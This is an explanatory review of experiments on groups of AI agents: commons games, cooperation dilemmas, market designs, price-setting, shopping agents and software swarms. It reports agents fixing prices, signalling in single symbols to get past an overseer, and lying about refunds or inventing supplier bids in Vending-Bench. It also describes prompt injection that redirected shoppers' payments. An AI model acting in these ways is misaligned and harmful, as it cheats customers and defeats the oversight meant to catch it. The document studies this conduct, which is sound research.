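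The key threshold is the most each agent can take without making the resource smaller next month. For example, a lake might hold 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch might double by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each forever, since the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If they take 12 tonnes each, the remaining 40 tonnes grow back to only 80, and if nobody cuts back, the lake is empty within a few months.

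In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), most models used up the shared resource. Only the largest and most powerful ones ever sustained it, and letting the agents talk to one another was key to success. One of Tilli's objections to such games is that a collapse doesn't show whether the agents were greedy or failed to work out the consequences. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than the threshold, so that poor arithmetic could not explain why an agent still took too much.

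The best survival rate, 54%, came from a 2024 model and should not be applied to current models. Researchers still use GovSim, and newer studies test which arrangements help a group restrain itself. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) places self-governing agents in GovSim, and related studies have tried elected leaders, sanctions and reputations.

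### A human experiment repeated with agents

People have played social dilemmas in laboratories for decades, so researchers can put agents into an experiment whose human results they already know. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, did this with a large Prisoner's Dilemma that people had played on a network. Each player keeps the same neighbours throughout and makes one choice per round, to cooperate or defect, which applies to all of them. A cooperator earns 7 points from each cooperating neighbour and a defector earns 10. Nobody earns anything from a neighbour who defects. With four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, a player gets 21 points for cooperating and 30 for defecting. If everybody cooperates, each player gets 28, and if everybody defects, each gets nothing.

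The agents played on the same two networks as the people. One was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other was an uneven network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the program changed everyone's neighbours each round, in the same sequence as in the original experiment. Each agent saw its neighbours' last choices and their payoffs, adjusted for how many neighbours they had. The prompts called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make a model less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma.

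Nine open-weight models first played on the lattice, and their behavior varied widely. Qwen3, which can reason at length before it answers, cooperated the most, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the reasoning. Llama models that other developers had modified to weaken their safety training also behaved differently from the originals. Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and the researchers used it for the rest of the study.

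As a group, Llama 4 agents behaved in a fairly human way. Their cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. The choice of network made little difference to either people or agents, although theorists had expected uneven networks to encourage cooperation. The agents matched the broad trend in the human results better than the small rises and falls from round to round. The researchers had chosen Llama 4 because it fit the human results on the lattice, which partly explains its agreement there and makes the uneven network a fairer test.

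The resemblance is weaker at the level of individuals. The table shows how often players cooperated on average and the standard deviation across players in percentage points.

| Condition | People, average | Agents, average | People, spread | Agents, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
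| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

Some people cooperated nearly always and others hardly ever, while the agents, all copies of one model, mostly cooperated at close to the agents' average rate. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared both groups with a hypothetical population in which everyone cooperates at random with the same probability, set to the human average. In two of the four conditions (the uneven network with fixed neighbours and the lattice with changing ones), this random population came closer than Llama 4 to the spread of human behaviour.

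The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People became steadily more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours did, and their response depended on whether they had just cooperated themselves. Agents often reacted more sharply, and on the lattice, those that had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more neighbours cooperated. For agents that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating typically differed from the human probability by about 40 percentage points. The original researchers had suspected that some people were playing at random, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with random players, which narrowed the gap to about 26 points.

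Giving the agents personas made no important difference, and Qwen3 agents also varied less than people. This is a problem for using agents as stand-ins for the public when testing a policy, because two populations can reach the same level of cooperation by different rules, and a change in incentives may then move them in different directions. Differing from people is not a flaw when the research is about AI agents themselves, but researchers need to check findings about human groups before applying them to groups of agents.

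### How the rules of a simulation shape its result

Results depend heavily on how the players are allowed to meet, even when the agents and payoffs are the same. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) built a market with four buyers, who value the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade once per period. The best outcome is three trades, between the three buyers with the highest values and the three sellers with the lowest costs, for a total gain of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Chupilkin ran four models under five sets of rules, with ten markets of five periods for each combination, and gave each agent its own value or cost and the market's history, but not the best outcome.

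- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gain.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive in random order and accept an open offer, post their own or pass. They achieved 71.5%.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers take them or leave them. This gave 66.5%.
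- In a posted-bid market, buyers name the prices instead, for 66.2%.
- In bilateral bargaining, a program pairs buyers with sellers at random and each side makes one proposal. This gave 56.4%.

The split of the gain between buyers and sellers also depended on which side named the prices. Buyers took 83.7% of the gain when sellers named them and 14.3% when buyers did, because the side naming the prices tended to make generous offers. Someone who had seen only one of these markets might have concluded that the models favour one side.

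Random pairing causes some of the loss in bargaining, because it sometimes matches the keenest buyer with the most expensive seller. Even if every pair that could gain from a trade made one, the total would average about 101 of the possible 120, or 84%. Google's Gemini came close to that average maximum in bargaining, with 81%, while Claude Sonnet reached 33%. In the continuous double auction, Claude Sonnet reached 81% and Gemini 35%. GPT-5, a reasoning model and the strongest overall, reached 98% in the call market and 57% in bargaining. A ranking of models from one market would therefore mislead anyone who planned to use them in another. Chupilkin concludes that researchers should report and vary the rules of interaction as carefully as they do the model and the prompt.

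The market is small, with one set of values and costs and only five periods, so the percentages are not fixed properties of these models. But the finding is relevant to all the games above. The naming game pairs agents at random, and De Marzo's experiment shows each agent the whole group. Both are rules of this kind.

### What the games leave out

Games like these can show that an effect exists and, in the best cases, how it arises. The preference for M is the clearest example, because readers can trace it from the single agent's responses to the group's choice. The games provide much weaker evidence of how often such effects occur elsewhere or how much harm they do. No agent in these experiments divides up work, uses a tool or takes an action that affects anyone outside the game. De Marzo told Dolan (2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*) that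 following the majority is an ingredient of coordination and should not be mistaken for an ability to collaborate on complex tasks.

Researchers have begun to add some of the missing features. In one variant of the naming game, Flint and colleagues let agents give short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that single agents lacked, and these preferences grew with group size, although cost limited how many sizes the researchers could test. Dolan also describes a study that used questions with a right answer, such as which of two lines matches a third. Models that were always right when asked alone began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen the wrong line, and did so more often when the group was called "scientists" than when it was called "kids". But the group existed only in the prompt, so the study tested single agents.

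Few experiments have mixed agents that run on different models. Every group in the naming game and in De Marzo's experiments ran on a single model, but agents that act for different principals will often run on different ones. Baronchelli recommends that developers test groups of agents at a range of sizes, according to Quadir's university account of the work. A test with five Llama agents would not have shown the reversal that appears at six.

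## Agents that buy, sell and set prices

When sellers cooperate, their customers usually pay higher prices, so markets are a natural place to look for collusion between agents. Many experiments build on the Bertrand game, an economic model of price competition. Several sellers offer the same good, and each chooses a price without seeing the others' choices. The seller with the lowest price makes all the sales, and sellers that tie for the lowest price split them equally.

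### Why undercutting pays only once

Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per unit, and customers buy 100 units per round. If all four keep to an agreed price of 15, they make a total profit of 500, or 125 each. A seller that drops to 14.99 sells all 100 units and makes 499, while the other three make nothing. Every seller has the same incentive to undercut, so in a game with a single round, theory predicts that the price will fall to about 10, where nobody makes a profit.

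In a repeated game, the other sellers can respond to a price cut. Suppose they respond by selling at cost forever. The undercutter then makes about 500 once and nothing afterwards, while a seller that keeps to the agreement makes 125 every round. Economists compare these using a discount factor, δ, which is how much a profit of 1 in the next round is worth today. If δ is 0.9, the next round's 125 is worth 112.50 now and the following round's is worth 101.25. Including the current round, the total is 125/(1 − δ) = 1,250, which is more than the undercutter makes. Undercutting is more profitable if δ is below 0.75.

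With n sellers and a joint profit of Π per round, the agreement can hold if

(Π/n) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. It rises because each seller in a larger group gets a smaller share of the agreed profit, while one who undercuts the others still takes all of it. The agreed price doesn't affect the threshold, because Π cancels out. The sellers don't have to talk to each other, as long as each expects a price cut to start a price war. But the argument fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a price cut in that round, so the sellers have no reason to keep to the agreement then or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier round.

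### Agents with and without a private channel

In the version Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents bought at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

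Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents could still see a public listings board and used it to match each other's prices to the penny. This is possible in theory even with eight sellers, because an agent that cares about total profit, whenever it is earned, has a discount factor close to 1. Anthropic doesn't report the number of runs or the prices the agents reached, so its account is good evidence that agents can collude in this game, but not of how often they do or how much customers lose.

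### Collusion without messages

Calvano and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that programs can reach high prices without communicating. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Q-learning needs long and costly training before it sets good prices, so critics doubted that businesses would use it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4, which needs no such training, into the same kind of market.

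Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Their products differed slightly, so the cheaper seller gained customers without taking all of them. Each agent saw both prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written for itself. Nobody told it how demand depended on price or that its rival was also a program. With a unit cost of 1, two sellers that each maximised their profit for the current period would charge 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92.

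Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. Both asked for the highest long-run profit, but one added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, but the average price was held to 1.69 by the prompt that mentioned undercutting. The prompt that warned about profitability led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

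The agents' notes suggest one reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons don't always reflect what drives its choices, so the researchers tested whether the notes affected prices. They returned to an early period of a run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the agent choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences in favour of undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore influence prices, though the effect of a single sentence is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

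The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, which Fish and colleagues interpret as consistent with rewards and punishments. But with the prompt that led to the highest prices, their estimates imply that if one seller cut its price by 0.20 and kept it there, the other would eventually cut its own by only about 0.04. A seller that moved from 1.80 to 1.60 would still make about 6% more after such a response. Unless a large, deliberate cut would have provoked a much stronger reaction, the price war the agents were avoiding would have been mild.

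The agents also did not respond to discounting as the theory predicts. When the researchers added to the undercutting prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make collusion harder, the average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689). The basic result still held with a model newer than GPT-4. In February 2026, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents with the profitability prompt charged 1.79 on average.

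In most of these runs, both sellers used the same model and prompt. Real competitors may buy their software from different vendors, and Anthropic links easy collusion to agents' tendency to act alike. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this by mixing cheap models from four companies in markets where four sellers could not message each other. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

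When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini agents 72%, DeepSeek agents 24% and GPT agents none. The GPT agents gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they competed. Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion, and only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to keep prices high in mixed markets, but it made less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut it. Lee kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so stronger models that reason at length may behave differently.

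### When sellers talk but buyers can refuse

In these pricing games, a formula stands in for the customers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues used agents as both buyers and sellers. Each lot of metal cost the five sellers $80 and was worth $100 to the five buyers. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could name a price, and a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. Each matched pair traded one lot at the midpoint between their two prices.

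The researchers varied whether sellers could message one another. In some sessions, they added a message from the company's CEO threatening to decommission any agent that didn't maintain healthy profit margins. In others, an overseer agent read the sellers' messages, after a warning that colluding sellers would lose their licence. The table's figures for lots sold, out of a maximum of 150, are rough estimates from the other two columns.

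| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and CEO's threat | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and CEO's threat | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could talk asked for higher prices, and another language model rated their written reasoning as more coordinated. But they seem to have made less money, because buyers refused many of their offers. Part of the difference between the first two rows may be luck, since each condition had ten sessions and the margins of error are wide. The CEO's threat had a much clearer effect on prices, and that effect persisted when the overseer was present.

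If the overseer detected strong collusion, the sellers could send at most five characters per message. Some then sent single symbols such as a downward arrow, which the others could read as a suggestion to lower prices. Oversight did reduce coordination when there was no threat from the CEO.

Agrawal and colleagues treat any price above $90 as higher than competition would produce. That benchmark is debatable, because with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would let everyone trade. A price of $96 might come from each seller bargaining hard on its own. The messages and reasoning are better evidence of collusion here than the price.

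### Shopping through an agent

A shopper's agent also has to find a seller and check what it offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, for studying this. Assistant agents act for customers, and service agents act for restaurants or building contractors. An assistant can search for businesses, message them, receive proposals and pay. The largest market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

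An order has value to a customer only if it includes every item and feature requested. That value is set at twice the order's average price, and the customer's gain is the value minus the price paid. For example, a customer might want a dish that costs $11 on average, from a restaurant with live music. Buying it for $9 at such a restaurant brings a gain of $22 − $9 = $13. Paying $9 for the same dish at a restaurant without live music brings a loss of $9.

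When the assistants received the three best matches directly, the best models came close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse when they had to write their own search queries. Raising the number of results from 3 to 100 further reduced customers' total gain, by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

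Assistants chose the first proposal they received in 60–100% of cases and almost never the third. They seem to have accepted the first satisfactory offer instead of waiting to compare. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. These percentages do not measure how much customers lose, since a customer loses nothing when the first offer is as good as the others. A business's place in the search results made little difference to the leading models' choices.

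The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some used familiar sales tricks, such as invented awards and customer reviews, or claims that nearby restaurants cause food poisoning. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding text that looks like instructions in material an agent will read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Neither buyers nor sellers could learn from earlier purchases, so shoppers could not avoid a business that had cheated them.

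### Real goods and unequal agents

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without checking back with the employees. They agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods, and one received the same model of snowboard that he already owned.

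Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person was randomly assigned Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with equal odds, which allowed a fair comparison. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

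People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as Opus users did, averaging 4.06 to the Opus users' 4.05 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than the model the agents ran on. Agents told to bargain hard sold items for about $6 more, but mainly because their owners had asked for higher prices. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on selling or buying. But the participants were colleagues trading spare belongings for a week, and companies competing for the same customers may benefit more from aggressive instructions.

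### A year of running vending machines

In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the startup Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Its score is its final bank balance, and its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

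One round in July 2026 closely resembled the Bertrand game. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) summarises. TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. One round is not enough to tell whether undercutting put Sol ahead.

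Claude models had been forming price cartels in this kind of test since at least February 2026, when Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed one. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes similar conduct by Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Besides fixing prices, the models lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this behavior to training specific to business tasks and training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents.

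Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the behaviours disappeared, but Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still engaged in one of them, price fixing, though less often than its predecessors. It also made less money than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that at the highest reasoning setting the model filled its memory sooner and lost track of earlier events, so its better conduct may not explain the lower earnings.

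The change suggests that training can produce or remove much of this conduct even when the instructions still ask for maximum profit. However, this was not a controlled experiment, because successive models can differ in many other ways and Anthropic removed both kinds of training at once. The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls the next model a step back towards the earlier ones. Anthropic then presented Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, but TechRepublic reported that in Andon Labs' simulations it invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

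### Whether matching prices is collusion

Identical prices are not enough to show collusion, because sellers in the Bertrand game also end up with identical prices, at about 10, when they compete as hard as they can. Telling collusion from competition requires knowing how high the prices are, which Anthropic did not report for its agents without a private channel. Even high prices are not conclusive, since Lee's GPT agents charged more than a monopolist would and lost money as a result, which looks more like poor pricing than coordination.

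To detect collusion, economists check whether sellers punish a price cut and later return to the high price. A researcher can force one seller to cut its price and watch how the others respond. If they only match the cut, they may be competing. If they drop below it for a while and then all go back up together, collusion is the better explanation.

Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly, as any case where algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to. If Anthropic's silent sellers kept their prices well above 10, they colluded in this sense. But Lee points out that competition law generally requires an agreement. The price floors that agents set in the private channel look much more like an agreement than the matching of prices on a public board does.

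Being told to maximise profit doesn't fully explain how the agents behaved, because Lee gave every model the same instructions and the results ranged from no extra profit to 79% of what a monopoly would gain. The wording of the prompt does matter, as the experiments by Fish and colleagues and the CEO's threat both show, but adding a rule against collusion may not help much. *Institutional AI* (2026) returned to an earlier experiment in which pairs of firms had divided up a market without communicating. According to Lee's summary, outside enforcement reduced collusion, while a prohibition in the prompt did not.

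### What a competition authority could infer

An authority that finds messages like those in Anthropic's private channel has direct evidence of coordination, but must still decide whether the owners are responsible for an agreement they may not have known about. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Asking the software beforehand would not have protected the owners, since ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a seller into collusion.

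When there are no messages to examine, the authority can compare margins before and after sellers adopt pricing software. In the study of German filling stations, margins in markets with two competitors rose after both had adopted it, but not when only one had. This suggests that interaction between the programs raised margins, since a program that was simply better at pricing should have helped its owner even when the rival did not have one.

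Profits could mislead an investigator about which seller was responsible for high prices. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to keep prices high, but the sellers that priced just below it made more money. The investigator could learn more by running the companies' own agents in a simulated market, cutting one seller's price and recording how the others respond. The test would need the same models and prompts that the companies used, because a small change to either can produce a different result.

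## Agents that share a workspace

Agents that write software together edit the same files and run programs on the same machines, so one agent can help another, or duplicate or destroy its work. Besides the pricing game, Anthropic's August 2026 study covers five kinds of experiment with groups of Claude agents, most of which involve shared software work. An unsigned blog post, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), points out that Anthropic released no formal paper, appendix or code with the study. Readers therefore have to rely on the study's summary figures.

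### Searching for security flaws

Agents can easily divide up a search for security flaws, because one agent missing a flaw in a file does not spoil the others' work. Anthropic instructed 45 agents to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. The agents had identical instructions, separate virtual machines and a shared forum. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that did not communicate and assigned each a different section of the code.

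The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview. Tokens are the word fragments that a model generates. The middle row is an estimate based on Anthropic's statement that roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside the projects' core directories.

| | Flaws found | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Swarm, core directories only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |
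| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

Over all the code, the swarm found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents. But the independent agents were told to search only the core directories, while the swarm could search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Counting only flaws in the core directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable. At a steady pace, the swarm would have found about 32 core flaws with the 6.5 million tokens that the independent agents used to find 21. That is about 50% more, though a lead of that size could be luck. The estimate slightly understates the swarm's rate in the core, because it counts all 27 million tokens the swarm used, including those spent elsewhere.

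Most of the swarm's lead therefore seems to come from its freedom to choose where to search. Anthropic did not test independent agents with the same freedom, so the experiment cannot show how much the forum contributed.

The independent agents added only 9 flaws to the 266 the swarm found. If the swarm had kept up its pace, it would have found about 64 more with another 6.5 million tokens. Anthropic nonetheless calls the methods largely complementary, and only 12 flaws appeared on both lists.

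The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in a real attack than in this test. Many agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent can tell another what to look for, which helps when an attack has to combine several flaws.

### Building one program

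Coordination gets harder when agents depend on one another's work. Anthropic examined this with the swarms of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. It tracked two measures. The merge fraction is the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) that the agents had merged by the end. Code sharing measures how much agents worked in the same files. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score averages this over its files, weighting each file by the proportion that the agent wrote itself. If p is that proportion, the score is

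Σp(1 − p) / Σp.

For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and 10% of another scores (0 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 1.1, or about 0.08. An unweighted average would be 0.45. The weighting prevents an agent that mostly keeps to its own files from looking cooperative just because it fixed a few lines in someone else's.

The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked in the same files but rarely got their changes merged. In swarms of 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, many of which conflicted, and they abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but the median agent wrote nearly everything in its own files, so there was little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, merged a high fraction of its pull requests with relatively high code sharing. The merged fraction fell as swarms grew, most steeply for the two oldest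 models.

Neither measure shows whether the program is any good, and all the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and players would have struggled to understand the interfaces.

Anthropic also tried three prompts. One told agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. Similarly, in 1,902 runs with smaller teams, Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, found that naming one agent the coordinator did not make it a hub for messages or reliably improve success. At Cursor, by contrast, dividing agents into planners and workers did help. The blog post about Anthropic's study suggests that a title may not be enough, because the CEO could not cancel work and had no control over a budget.

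Destefanis and Aste also recorded a failure that would not show up in merge counts. They split an eight-step calculation among eight agents, one step each. All ten runs failed because the agents never settled whether to round at every step or only at the end, though they discussed it in every run. The decision fell at the boundary between two agents' steps, and neither agent was responsible for it.

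In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents each added one feature to the same open-source program. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code, and the two could communicate only by sending messages. Messages reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents could agree on which lines each would edit and still build features that did not work together. Conflicts occurred in 29% of cases when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% otherwise.

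### When a team beats one agent

The pairs in *CooperBench* also did worse than a single agent that had to add both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the single agent's rate. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Better instructions may not close the gap between pairs and single agents. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents that divided a program between them scored at least 25 percentage points below a single agent, even when the instructions named the data structures to use.

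Teams also tend to use more computing power than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to limit how much each can use. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four team designs on six kinds of task, using up to nine models. In one design, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. Of the other three, one put an orchestrator in charge, one let all the agents talk to one another, and one did both. The researchers set the same maximum number of reasoning steps for teams and single agents. The table shows the best and worst team results for each task as a relative change from the single agent's result.

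| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average over all tasks and designs was −0.3%, but results varied widely. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting, in that order. A team that split these steps among different agents used up its budget on messages about them.

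Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but this is a loose rule at best. One team design still did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, which are above the threshold, while teams hardly helped on command-line tasks, which are well below it. How well a task divides into parts seems a better guide to whether a team will help. The researchers' full statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out test cases.

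For questions that require several facts, Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a mathematical reason to expect no gain. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in its context and M the messages that a team's members would pass on instead. Because the messages come from C, they cannot reveal more about the answer than C does:

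I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent that makes perfect use of C should therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

Tran and Kiela then tested five team designs, giving each team and the single agent the same budget of tokens for reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, and the best team design, a debate between two agents, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap between the single agent and the best team was 0.3 points. Teams did better than the single agent when the budget was too small for either to reason usefully, and when the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones. The second result is consistent with the theory, because the single agent could no longer make good use of C.

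The inequality has little bearing on the search for security flaws. One agent can't keep fifteen software projects in view, so the relevant comparison is with many agents that do not communicate. The inequality also leaves out time. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe 1,000 agents with a shared database that reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A few months earlier, dozens of agents on an older model had needed 11 days. If all 1,000 agents worked throughout, they used 30,000 agent-hours, probably more than the earlier team did. A large team can be worth using for its speed even if it uses more agent-hours.

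Comparisons of token use also depend on which measure the researchers choose. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents in software projects from 1 to 32 and found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight. But total token use rose with every increase in the number of agents, and tokens per agent does not reflect software quality, so the result does not show that eight is the best team size.

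Most of these comparisons used models from 2025, and better models could change the results in either direction. Teams of better models may coordinate more efficiently, but a single agent using a better model would also leave less for a team to improve.

### Copies that make the same choice

One drawback of a team is that its members may all do the same thing. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time in an early version of the game experiment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

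Agents still made similar choices when they could communicate. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which reduced everyone's rewards.

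Anthropic attributes this to the similarity between copies of a model, which can differ only in their contexts and the software around them. Here both were nearly identical. Anthropic expects people to vary more. That is plausible, but it had no human comparison group, and a few dozen programmers given the same instructions might also choose the same obvious branch name.

The consequences were worse in an experiment where agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. Without any way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. At that rate, just 22 agents could send about that many requests in an hour.

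Similarity may not fully explain the flood. Quite different agents might also have flooded the queue, because an agent that asks more often than its rivals has a better chance of a slot. The queue is a social dilemma, like the lake in GovSim. Identical copies make the dilemma worse because no agent is likely to hold back.

Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) covers five classic failures of collective action: overuse of a shared resource, proliferating rules, poor coordination, information cascades and free riding. The company has observed four of the five in its internal teams, which do real work and range from a few agents to thousands.

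An engineer at Anthropic kept parallel agents from picking the same job simply by having each write a small text file to claim its task. For the queue, the blog post about the August study recommends that the system limit requests and enforce waiting times. A forum where agents agree on rules could also work, but Anthropic cautions that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

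Agents outside the laboratory will have more varied contexts, and they will not all run on Claude. But Anderson points out that many agents at one company may work in the same codebase, where a single misleading feature could make them all misbehave at once. Anderson therefore recommends using models from a different family to monitor the agents.

### Deciding whom to believe

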